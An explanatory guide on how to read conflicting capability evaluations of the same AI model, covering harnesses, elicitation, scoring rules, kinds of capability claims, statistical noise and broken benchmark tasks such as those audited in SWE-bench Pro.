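# How to interpret conflicting capability evaluations of the same AI model

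## What a capability evaluation reports and how two can conflict

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, such as exam questions or faulty programs to repair, mark its answers and publish the result, usually as a percentage. Other people use that result to support a capability claim, which is a statement that the model can do a kind of task, with or without stated conditions, such as "This model can repair ordinary software bugs." Two evaluations of one model conflict when their results seem to support different claims, as when the model passes 90% of the tasks in one programming test and 40% in another.

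People need to resolve such conflicts for different reasons. Developers and regulators use evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to release, while firms use them to find out whether it can take over some of their work. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) observe in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* that both groups speak of "capability evaluations".

Official advice on running these tests is recent, and little of it covers what to do when the results disagree. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a draft set of practices. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the United States, Japan and the European Union, published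 guidance for independent evaluators. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers how to choose, run and debug automated tests, but expressly leaves out how to interpret their results.

### From a task to a published number

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA Diamond is among the simplest. It has 198 multiple-choice science questions, and an answer is correct if the model's letter matches the key. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on many models, has described the decisions an evaluator must still make to produce a score.

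The evaluator first chooses which company will run the model and which version to test, since one product name can cover several versions. When a developer releases a model for anyone to host, the hosts do not all run it the same way. Epoch AI found that some cut answers off at a shorter length than they advertised.

The harness, which many authors call a scaffold, is the software that presents tasks to a model, manages its memory and tools, and records its actions. For GPQA Diamond, it does little more than add an instruction to each question and extract the answer letter from the reply. It does much more when the model works as an agent, taking a series of actions such as opening files and running programs. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness by its control over what the model sees, how the model's actions take effect, and when the episode ends.

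Elicitation is everything evaluators do to draw out a model's best performance, such as prompting, tools, reasoning effort or further training. Epoch AI found that four popular software packages for running GPQA Diamond each worded the prompt differently, though two of the prompts differed only by a sentence telling the model to think step by step. The default temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, was 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on the package. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on one model, gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few questions. Reasoning effort is how much working a model does before it answers. Higher effort generally raises scores and costs, so NAAIMES advises evaluators to report the setting beside the result.

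A model may answer the same question differently each time, so evaluators make several attempts. Epoch AI says 8 to 32 runs are usual for a benchmark like this one. Eight runs produce 198 × 8 = 1,584 answers, and if 1,220 of them are right, the published score is 1,220 / 1,584, or 77%. Agent tasks take longer and cost more, so evaluators may run them fewer times. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports the mean of four runs, with partial credit on benchmarks that allow it.

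The mean is only one way to turn attempts into a score. If a model gets a question right in three of eight runs, that question counts as 0.375 in the mean. It counts as 1 under pass@8, which treats a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, and as 0 under a rule that requires the right answer in most of the runs.

The evaluation conditions of a result are the benchmark version, harness, elicitation, budget (the limit on time, money or generated text) and scoring rule behind it. Readers seldom see all of them. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. In one of their examples, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" leaves out that the score is accuracy on the advanced section of MATH-500, one version of the benchmark,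 and that the figure comes from the company Artificial Analysis.

### What the score records and what people infer from it

The 77% is the observed share of answers that matched the key on those questions, under those conditions. The ability to answer graduate-level science questions is a construct, which is an ability or trait that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. It has to be inferred from the score, and the inference can be wrong even when the evaluator has counted every answer correctly.

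*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an example from law. A model does well on questions about legal texts that the test supplies. Its success fits three claims equally well: that it is good at legal reasoning in general, that it can answer questions about a text in front of it, or that it recognises patterns in questions from familiar sources. These claims imply the same results on every test item but different results when a lawyer asks for a memo on current law, with live research and citations. Adding more questions of the original kind may not help distinguish between them.

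Two accurately recorded scores cannot contradict each other, because each is a record of what happened on one occasion. Any contradiction is between the wider claims that people base on the scores, so an investigation has to ask what claims each score supports as well as whether the score is correct.

### Four kinds of conflict

The simplest conflict arises when one benchmark is run under two harnesses. Suppose the benchmark contains 100 software bugs. A model repairs 62 of them when the harness lets it run the program's own tests and try again, but only 41 when the harness accepts just its first attempt. Such gaps are common. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, the model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under a standard harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, a commercial coding product, according to leaderboard figures cited in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the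 Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). *OfficePrism* (2026) provides better controlled evidence, comparing ten models on business tasks under the same five harnesses, with two different packages. The gap between the best and worst harness for a given model and package had a median of 8.6 percentage points and a maximum of 15.4.

Two benchmarks that claim to test the same ability can also disagree. Suppose that both claim to test data analysis. The first consists of multiple-choice questions about a printed table, and the model scores 88%. The second supplies a folder of untidy files and requires a written report, and the model scores 35%. Those tasks are very different, but results can also diverge when the tasks look much more alike. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks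 in which an agent must make existing programs run faster. Eight systems had public results on both, and the two official rankings put 9 of the 28 possible pairs in opposite order.

Evaluators can get conflicting results from the same set of runs if they apply different scoring rules. Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of ten tasks. It succeeds on all five attempts at two tasks, on one attempt at each of six others, and on none at the last two. The table shows the model's score under three rules.

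| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all attempts | (2 × 5 + 6 × 1) / 50 | 32% |
| At least one success in five | 8 / 10 | 80% |
| Success on all five attempts | 2 / 10 | 20% |

This explains part of the disagreement that Chen and colleagues found. SWE-fficiency's scoring rule gives so much weight to small speed-ups that a system's ten worst tasks can account for more than half of its score. When Chen and colleagues capped the penalty and left the programs unchanged, six of the eight systems changed rank. Changing the scoring stage does not always matter, though. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a test in which a second AI model re-marked nine models' stored answers to cybersecurity questions. The two markers agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and no model's score moved by more than 0.22 points. That test replaced the marker but kept the rules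 for a correct answer, which probably explains much of the difference from Chen and colleagues' result.

The last kind of conflict is between a developer's figure and an independent one. A developer might announce 81%, using its own harness and the highest reasoning effort, while an outside laboratory that uses the public service at its default settings gets 66%. The two differ in their interests as well as their methods. Developers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their models look strong, as *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes, and Canada's innovation department (ISED), in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks evaluators to disclose any relationship with the developer. A developer's figure can still be right, and on GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI found that developers' scores matched those of independent runs.

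It is hard to tell how often the two disagree, because most results have no second source. Reuel and colleagues found that a single party had reported 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection. Of the pairs that several parties had reported, 7.2% diverged by more than 5%. Among 181 groups of results that came from more than one organisation and used the same metric, the share was 51.9%. These rates are too far apart for either to work well as a general estimate, and the 5% threshold does not account for chance variation.

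### Two readings, and the possibility of a mistake

Any of these conflicts can be read in two main ways. The results may be complementary, meaning that they differ but can all be correct, because each describes the model under different conditions or in a different respect. Or they may leave an unsupported claim, which is a capability claim that the results together do not justify, though it may still be true.

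Both readings assume that the evaluators measured what they intended to measure, and sometimes they did not. In its own trials, Epoch AI found that some hosting companies returned error messages or empty replies when busy, and it counted those replies as wrong answers. One host never received the setting for reasoning effort, so a model performed the same at all three levels. A score labeled "high effort" after such a run is wrong, and there is no need to explain it in terms of the model's abilities. To catch such faults, NAAIMES recommends a small trial run and a comparison with published scores. It tells evaluators to investigate any large discrepancy, though the discrepancy alone does not show which score is wrong.

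A reader cannot tell from the scores alone which of these situations has arisen. For example, a model might score 90% on one test of finding security flaws in software and 40% on another, with 100 tasks in each. Below are three invented accounts of how those two scores could have come about.

In one case, the first test shows the model a page of code that contains a flaw, and the second gives it an entire program to search. Both scores are correct, and together they show that the model usually spots a flaw on a single page but misses most of those in a whole program. The evidence still doesn't support an unqualified claim that the model "finds security flaws".

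In another case, both tests use whole programs of similar size and difficulty, with the same harness, budget and scoring rule. The evaluators check the runs, find no error, and cannot name a condition that would explain the 50-point gap. Until somebody can, the claim that the model reliably finds flaws in whole programs is unsupported. Quoting the 90% score and ignoring the 40% would be arbitrary, and the average of 65% might not describe either set of programs.

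In the remaining history, the two tests are equivalent, but a fault at the hosting company left 55 of the 100 replies empty during the second. The model got 40 of the other 45 tasks right, and the evaluator divided by 100 to get a score of 40%. Dividing by the 45 tasks it answered gives 89%, which removes the conflict, though the missing tasks need a rerun before anyone can be sure. The error could as easily be in the first test. If the model had come across a file of solutions in the test environment, the 90% would be the figure to discard.

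Someone judging two conflicting scores therefore starts by writing down the exact capability claim, then checks for chance, faulty test items and differences in scoring. Next, they check the harness and the elicitation, and then whether the benchmarks measure the same ability. If some disagreement remains, they judge whether the results are complementary, how much weight each deserves and whether to combine them. If they can't settle this, they need a new test that can.

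## Stating the capability claim that the results are meant to test

Whether two scores conflict depends on the claim they are used to test. The model in the earlier example repairs 62 of 100 software bugs with retries and 41 without. The score of 62 is enough to support the claim that the model can repair at least half of these bugs with a suitable harness, and the score of 41 does not weaken it. The claim that the model repairs at least half of them with both harnesses is false, because it repaired only 41 without retries. A sentence such as "This model can repair software bugs" does not specify which claim is meant.

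### Four claims behind one sentence

The sentence has at least four possible meanings. It could mean that the model succeeds under some reasonable elicitation, which excludes tricks such as putting the answer in the prompt. This is an existence claim. Existence claims matter in safety testing because a malicious user needs only one method that works.

The claim may be that the model repairs 62% of the bugs under stated evaluation conditions (a fixed-conditions claim). Of the four types of claim, this is the closest to what evaluators observe.

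A reliability claim is a claim that the model succeeds across a range of conditions, for example with any harness that a firm's programmers are likely to use. A vague description of that range makes the claim vague.

A general-ability claim is that the model has some ability, such as skill at tracing software bugs, and that this ability explains its successes. People usually make such claims to predict how the model will do on untested tasks.

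The table shows how one result bears on each claim. A success is a properly run evaluation in which the model reaches the level named in the claim, and a failure is one in which it does not.

| Claim | After one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: succeeds under some reasonable elicitation | Established, unless the success came from luck, memory or a shortcut | Still open, since other elicitation might work |
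| Fixed conditions: scores X under stated conditions | Supported if the conditions match; otherwise unaffected | Weakened if the conditions match and chance cannot explain the gap; otherwise unaffected |
| Reliability: succeeds across a stated range of conditions | Slightly supported, for one point in the range | Refuted if the conditions fall within the range and the claim allows no exceptions |
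| General ability: has an ability that explains its successes | Slightly supported, since other explanations also predict the success | Slightly weakened, since something unrelated may have blocked the ability |

An existence claim is easy to establish but hard to refute, because somebody can always try another prompt. An evaluator who stops trying prompts too early may report an inability the model does not have. The reverse is true of reliability claims, which are hard to establish because any untested condition could be an exception.

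Some apparent disputes come from confusing different capability claims. A developer that announces 81% at the highest reasoning effort has evidence for an existence claim, that the model can reach this score under some settings. A laboratory that gets 66% at the default settings has evidence against the claim that customers will see 81% whatever settings they use. Both can be right, but they will keep arguing if each thinks the other is talking about what the model "can do".

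### The labels that developers put on benchmarks

Readers often have to work out the capability claim themselves, and the labels on published scores can mislead them. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. They compared the developers' descriptions of these benchmarks with what the benchmarks' creators said the benchmarks measured.

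LiveCodeBench was one of the most popular benchmarks. Its creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the release announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai put it under "reasoning" in some announcements, and DeepSeek and Z.ai also linked it to agentic work. Some companies changed their own labels, with xAI moving from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" and Alibaba using headings that included "post-training" and "text". Baack and colleagues found similar inconsistencies across all the benchmarks.

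Not all of these labels are claims about an ability. "Text" may only be a heading that separates written tests from tests with images, so the 53.7% probably overstates how much developers disagree about what LiveCodeBench measures. "Reasoning" does name an ability, but it includes reasoning about law, medicine and everyday planning, which a set of programming problems doesn't test.

GPQA Diamond has a similar history. Its creators wanted material for experiments on how people can check answers that even experts struggle to verify, but developers now use it in announcements as evidence of broad knowledge or reasoning. Its questions are 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. Baack and colleagues examined the five most popular benchmarks of general knowledge, including GPQA Diamond, and found that the creators of all five distinguish knowledge from reasoning but none of them defines the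 difference.

Loose labels can make compatible results seem to conflict. If a developer reports 85% for "reasoning" on programming problems and an outside group reports 55% for "reasoning" on legal questions, the results have only the label in common. Readers can seldom check a label against other developers' use of the same test, since 63.2% of the benchmarks were each highlighted by only one developer. It is safer to ignore the label and base the claim on the tasks and the scoring rule.

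The study covers one year and leaves out model cards, the more technical documents developers publish about their models, where the descriptions may be more careful. One author assigned the benchmarks to categories, and the other two reviewed the results. Neither limit casts much doubt on the finding about labels, since anyone can check that finding against the announcements.

### Why a failure or a success can mislead

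Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the ability a person or system has, from performance, what the person or system does on a particular occasion. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, illustrates the difference with research on infants. Infants younger than about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth. The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that they do not understand that hidden objects still exist. Many later researchers have argued that infants understand this much earlier, but forget about the toy or cannot coordinate the movements needed to get it.

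Language models can also fail for reasons unrelated to the capability being tested. Mitchell cites a 2024 experiment by Hu and Frank on several fairly small models. The probabilities the models assigned to sentences showed that they could tell good grammar from bad, but they did poorly when asked to judge whether a sentence was grammatical.

Successes can be just as misleading. In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof, and an official inquiry found his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been using small changes in the questioner's expression to judge when to stop tapping.

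*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives two similar cases from machine learning. Kıcıman and colleagues wanted to test GPT-4's causal reasoning with a well-known set of causes and effects, but found that the model had largely memorised the set. McCoy and colleagues studied an older model, BERT, which scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, mostly by using simple shortcuts such as answering yes when the two sentences shared enough words. When the researchers wrote examples in which these shortcuts gave wrong answers, BERT's scores dropped.

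One set of experiments found both kinds of error in the same models. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), a paper from Mitchell's group, tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a benchmark of grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows how some coloured grids change according to a simple rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The researchers also asked the models to state the rule, and judged the statements by hand.

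Mitchell reports that when the models received the grids as arrays of numbers and produced the right answer, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for humans who got the answer right. In the other cases, the models gave a rule that was wrong, or one that fitted the examples but missed the concept behind them. Some of their rules relied on the numbers that stood for colours, which a person looking at the picture would never see. At that rate, a model that got 80 out of 100 grids right would have stated the intended rule for about 56 of them.

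The models solved few of the puzzles given as images. In some cases, though, they stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid because they had misjudged its size. Accuracy therefore understated their grasp of the concepts when the puzzles were given as images, although it overstated their grasp when the puzzles were given as numbers.

A model's stated rule may not describe how it reached its answer. The researchers found that the stated rules nearly always matched the grids the models then produced. This is some evidence that the models used those rules, but a model could also have reached a grid in another way and fitted a description to it. Newer models may do better than these percentages suggest.

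### Ability as success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin propose a definition of capability meant to deal with both misleading failures and misleading successes. They start from the definition they think most researchers use without stating it, which is that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of background conditions.

Background conditions are the features of a test that are part of neither the task nor the model, like the lighting in a room where an expert examines vases. Harding and Sharadin treat a language model as its trained network, which takes in a piece of text and scores every possible continuation. They count the prompt, the method of choosing words from those scores and any surrounding software as background conditions. They regard this boundary as largely a matter of convenience. If software stays the same in every evaluation, it makes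 sense to treat it as part of the model, so a company that always sells a model with the same surrounding software might reasonably test the two together.

The usual definition allows for misleading failures, because a model that fails under one prompt may succeed under another, but not for misleading successes. Suppose we prompt a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and in the same prompt ask for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but nobody would take this as evidence that it can add.

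Harding and Sharadin therefore say that a model can do a task if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". More precisely, there must be some set of background conditions in which, reliably across examples of the task, the model's output is correct if the best explanation of that output is that the model was directed at doing the task.

"Trying" here does not imply any desire or awareness. Harding and Sharadin suggest a test of it that uses only the model's outputs. Evaluators make two sorts of change to the question:

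- They change something that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24. The output should change.
- They change something that does not matter, such as replacing the plus sign with the word "plus". The output should stay the same.

An output counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes. A model instructed to say 57 fails the first check because it still says 57 when the numbers change. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 might also say 57, but it would probably give a different number if only the wording changed. Evaluators should make only changes that the model could encounter in use. If all its users write in English, its response to a question in Finnish is irrelevant.

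Suppose evaluators give a model 200 questions under one set of background conditions. The model declines to answer 40. On another 30 it gives the right answer, but it repeats that answer after the evaluators change the facts, so it is probably reciting from memory. The other 130 outputs pass the test for trying, and 91 of these are correct. The ordinary score is (91 + 30) / 200, or 60.5%. The success rate among attempts is 91 / 130, or 70%. The method excludes the 40 failures and 30 successes because neither group shows what happens when the model attempts the task.

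The evaluators keep the background conditions fixed while they go through the questions, then repeat the exercise under other conditions. The model has the ability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin do not fix a success rate that counts as reliable, because it depends on the ability. For hate speech, a single situation in which the model produces it may be enough to cause concern. They also warn against relying on a narrow range of attempts. If a model attempts only 10 of 200 questions and answers nine correctly, its 90% success rate is poor evidence of a general ability.

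To test a claim about a product, evaluators vary only what its users can vary, which is often just the prompt. Suppose a company adds a filter that blocks all of a model's harmful answers. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model still has the harmful ability, but not as deployed. An evaluator who tests the model without the filter and one who tests the product could then get opposite results, and both would be correct.

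This also explains why a failure should count against the ability only if the model was trying. A model that refuses every request for a fraudulent email scores zero on a test of writing them. That score reflects how often the model attempts the task, not how good its emails would be. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human feedback largely makes models attempt harmful tasks less often while leaving the underlying skill in place.

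Elicitation can affect whether a model attempts the right task and whether it succeeds. Solved examples in a prompt can help the model attempt the right task, while asking for step-by-step reasoning raises its chance of success once it does. When two prompts produce different scores, comparing the numbers of attempts and correct answers may show which of these changed.

### Objections to the conditional analysis

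The most serious objection is that evaluators could define "trying" to suit the result they want. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 tasks right. An enthusiast decides that it wasn't trying on 50 of its 60 failures, excludes those tasks, and reports a success rate of 40 / 50, or 80%. A sceptic could likewise dismiss the successes as recitation. If evaluators can excuse every failure, no result could show that the model lacks the ability.

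Harding and Sharadin answer that evaluators must choose the test for whether a model is trying before they see the results, and apply it to every output. The test depends on how the output responds to changes in the question, so an output can pass it and still be wrong. Choosing the test in advance prevents evaluators from inventing excuses case by case. They must still decide which changes matter to the task, and Harding and Sharadin accept that this can be difficult. In translation, for instance, almost any change to the text should change the output, which leaves few changes to use in the second check.

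Their test can also mistake a failure for a non-attempt, and advance registration cannot fix this. A model that is bad at addition might give 56 as the sum of 23 and 34, then 58 when the question is reworded. Because the answer changed when it should have stayed the same, the test classes it as a non-attempt and discards the error. An erratic model would have many of its failures discarded this way and look better than it is.

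The best reply is that, as Harding and Sharadin say, the definition depends on the best explanation of an output, and the two checks are only one way to find that explanation. Answers that cluster around the correct sum are easier to explain as faulty addition than as random guesses, so a better test would keep them as failed attempts. This reply preserves the definition, but it restores some of the discretion that the fixed test was supposed to take away from evaluators.

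Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing the number of discarded outputs and calculating the success rate with and without them. In the enthusiast's example, the model succeeds 40% of the time if the 50 disputed outputs count as failures and 80% if they count as non-attempts. Both rates support a claim that the model succeeds at least a third of the time, but a claim of at least two-thirds holds only if the disputed outputs are excluded.

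Another objection concerns a model whose safety training is so effective that no prompt could make it attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems odd to say that it can produce hate speech. Philosophers have long raised cases like this against similar accounts of human ability. Harding and Sharadin would be willing to borrow an amendment from Mandelkern and colleagues, which requires that some action be available to the model that would typically lead to success if the model tried it. For a model that produces text, they measure availability by how likely the model is to produce the words in question. If a model makes no attempts during an evaluation, evaluators can't calculate a success rate and should say so instead of reporting zero.

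Harding and Sharadin also concede that a test of outputs cannot separate two abilities that would produce the same outputs in all conditions. Understanding language and having an extremely good sense of which words occur together might be such a pair. Researchers would have to study the inside of the network to tell them apart. This gap in the theory seldom matters when two evaluations conflict, because the outputs already differ.

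### How realists and pluralists read the same scores

People who agree on the conditions and on what counts as an attempt may still disagree about what a score is evidence of. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace many disputes in the field to different ideas of what intelligence is. Realists, in their sense, believe that intelligence is one universal capacity, that science can discover how it works, and that it is possible to rank systems by how closely they approach it. Pluralists believe in many different capacities, each tied to its own setting, with no common scale on which to compare them. (Realism about scientific models is a separate question.)

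Oldenburg and colleagues do not discuss a pair of scores like the earlier ones for "data analysis", 88% on questions about a printed table and 35% on reports from untidy files. But their account of the two positions suggests how each side would interpret those scores if both were accurate.

A realist would tend to see two imperfect measurements of one underlying capacity. They would take the 88% as evidence that the model has much of that capacity, and the 35% as a sign that a component is missing, perhaps in planning or in handling long documents, which better engineering or more training could supply. They would naturally combine the scores into an overall figure and use it to rank the model against others. The gap would puzzle them, because they expect one capacity to produce similar results on both tests unless something interferes.

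A pluralist may see no conflict between the scores, because answering questions about a table and making sense of a messy folder are different problems, and success at one gives no reason to expect success at the other. If anything is wrong, it is the use of one label for both tests. The pluralist would report the scores separately and refuse to average them. The 35% might reflect a basic mismatch between how the model works and what the task requires, which a larger model would not fix.

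Oldenburg and colleagues describe these positions as the ends of a spectrum. Someone might believe that intelligence is a single process and still prefer separate tests, because no good universal measure exists yet. Many benchmarks also mix the two approaches by scoring subjects separately and then combining the scores into one ranking.

Oldenburg and colleagues argue that more data will not settle disagreements of this kind, because the two sides differ over what intelligence is. That seems too strong when the disputed claim is only about data analysis. A realist about intelligence can accept that two particular tests have little in common, and a pluralist can accept that two similar tasks draw on the same skill. Evidence from many models would help. If models that improve on the table questions usually improve on the reports too, a shared ability becomes more plausible, although a pluralist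 could reply that developers had simply trained them on more material of both kinds.

Both sides can accept that the model scores 88% on the first test and 35% on the second under the conditions the evaluators recorded. They disagree about the general claim that the model is "good at data analysis". A firm that wants reports written from untidy files does not need to settle that disagreement, because the second score bears directly on that work.

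## Checking for chance, faulty test items and scoring rules

Two scores for the same model may differ by chance, because some test items are broken, or because the evaluators counted the same behaviour differently. It makes sense to rule out these causes before trying to explain the gap in terms of the model's abilities.

### How far luck can separate two scores

A model that answers 77% of a set of science questions might have scored 74% or 80% on another set of the same difficulty. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. In the simplest case, each question scores 1 or 0 and the model has a probability p of getting any question right. A right answer is then 1 − p above the average and a wrong one is p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is

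p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p) / n). About 95% of the time, the score will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true rate.

When two scores are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). Divide the observed difference by this standard error to get z. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if z is more than 1.96 from zero, which would happen by luck alone only 5% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out these formulas for tests of language models. A review by Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of benchmark papers.

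In Epoch AI's experiment with gpt-oss on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across settings. Treating the lowest and highest scores as independent single runs gives:

- Standard error at 74%: √(0.74 × 0.26 / 198) = 3.1 points
- Standard error at 80%: √(0.80 × 0.20 / 198) = 2.8 points
- Standard error of the difference: √(3.1² + 2.8²) = 4.2 points
- z = 6 / 4.2 = 1.4

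Luck would produce a gap of six points or more about 16% of the time, so the experiment does not show whether the settings matter. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +14 points, which is consistent with no effect or a large one. By contrast, the model that repaired 62 of 100 bugs with retries repaired 41 without them. That difference has a z of 3.0, so luck is a poor explanation for it.

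Conflicts between benchmarks can disappear in the same way. In an example Miller invented, the model Galleon beats Dreadnought by 2.5 points on a mathematics benchmark of 5,000 questions but trails by 3.1 points on a programming benchmark of 164 questions and by 2.7 on a multilingual one. Only the mathematics difference is statistically significant, even though counting wins would favor Dreadnought. On the programming benchmark, the interval for Galleon's score minus Dreadnought's runs from −7.2 to +1.0, which includes zero.

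The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. DROP, a reading comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP was about three times what the formula gives.

### Pairing the results question by question

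Epoch AI used the same 198 questions in both settings, so the scores are not independent. A question that is hard under one prompt is usually hard under another, and this shared difficulty does not contribute to the gap between the scores. A paired test removes it by subtracting one result from the other on every question and calculating the standard error from those differences.

Suppose one setting gets 147 questions right (74%) and the other gets 159 (80%). The second setting alone is right on 24 questions, the first alone on 12, and they agree on the other 162. The paired standard error is 3.0 points and z is 2.0, just over the threshold. If they disagree more often, with the second alone right on 36 questions and the first alone on 24, the standard error rises to 3.9 points and z falls to 1.6. The averages are the same in both cases, so the test requires question-by-question results.

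### What repeated runs do to the calculation

How repeated runs change the standard error depends on the claim. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of chance. Prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another set would have been slightly easier or harder. More runs reduce prediction noise but not data noise.

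In the earlier example, a model answered the same 198 questions in eight runs, and 77% of its 1,584 answers were correct. Treating those answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 points. This is a safe upper limit for a fixed-conditions claim about these 198 questions, because only prediction noise matters. It is too small for a claim about graduate-level science questions in general, because the eight runs repeat the same questions. The right standard error for that broader claim is between 1.1 points and the 3.0 points of a single run. Miller warns against pooling answers in this way when the claim is about the wider set of possible questions.

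Miller also calculates the smallest gap that a benchmark of 198 questions has an 80% chance of detecting. It is 13.2 points with one answer per question from each of two models, and 7.5 points with ten. Epoch AI's six-point gap is smaller than both. However, these figures assume that the two models differ considerably in which questions are hard for them, and one model under two prompts should differ much less. If changing the prompt shifted the chance of success by the same amount on every question, ten answers per question would reduce Miller's detectable gap to about 3.6 points.

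Scores vary more between runs than many readers expect when the model works as an agent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several models ten times each, changing nothing between the ten runs, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. The gap between the best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the model, harness and temperature. The runs usually diverged within the first few percent of the generated text, and these small early differences led to different approaches to the problem.

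Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied when the temperature was set to zero, which in theory makes a model's choices fixed. The variation came partly from how the computers process many requests in parallel. Lowering the temperature can also change what the evaluators are measuring. With the same harness, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero, so an evaluator who lowered the temperature to get a steadier score would have created an 11-point conflict.

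More runs make it possible to detect smaller gains, but halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites calculations by Bjarnason and colleagues showing that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs and a one-point gain about 36.

### Picking the extremes of a range

The figures of 74% and 80% are the lowest and highest in a range, which matters as much as pairing. Anyone who compares the best and worst of several settings has chosen the pair most likely to look different. If four settings had the same true score of 77%, and each had one independent run on 198 questions, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would average about 6 points, which is the gap Epoch AI found. Epoch AI also saw variation in this range when it left the implementation unchanged.

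The usual threshold for z is too lenient here because four settings make six pairs, and each pair is another chance of a false alarm. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and found at least one "significant" difference in 19% of the trials, though each test had a false-positive rate of 5%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of pairs. With six pairs, the threshold for z rises from 1.96 to 2.64. When Mandujano Reyes applied corrections of this kind to real results from six small models, only three of the five apparent differences remained significant.

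The same caution applies to conflicts that readers find for themselves. A reader who searches fifty pairs of published scores and picks the most striking contradiction should expect part of the difference to be due to chance.

### Test items that reject right answers or accept wrong ones

Statistical tests only deal with luck. If a benchmark marks the same correct answer wrong every time, a thousand runs will confirm the error.

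SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from changes that programmers made to real software. The model reads a description of the change and writes the code, which must pass hidden tests without breaking anything that worked before. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) audits the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents examined these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, experienced software engineers reviewed the 286, five to a task, and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the overall figure at about 30% and withdrew its advice to use the benchmark.

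OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. Some tests require details that the description never mentions. Some descriptions leave out requirements that nobody could reasonably guess, and others point the model towards the wrong behaviour. These three types cause correct or reasonable work to fail. The fourth type is a test that checks too little, so incomplete work passes.

In the eight months before the audit, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that failed all of them could score at most about 70%. The model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks, which is about 10% of all tasks.

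| | Agents' count | Engineers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Other tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Fewest broken tasks passed at 80.3% (587 passes) | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks whose main fault is a test that checks too little | about 30 | about 69 |
| Highest possible score on the other tasks at 23.3% (170 passes) | 32% | 35% |
| Lowest possible score on the other tasks at 80.3% | 73% | 70% |

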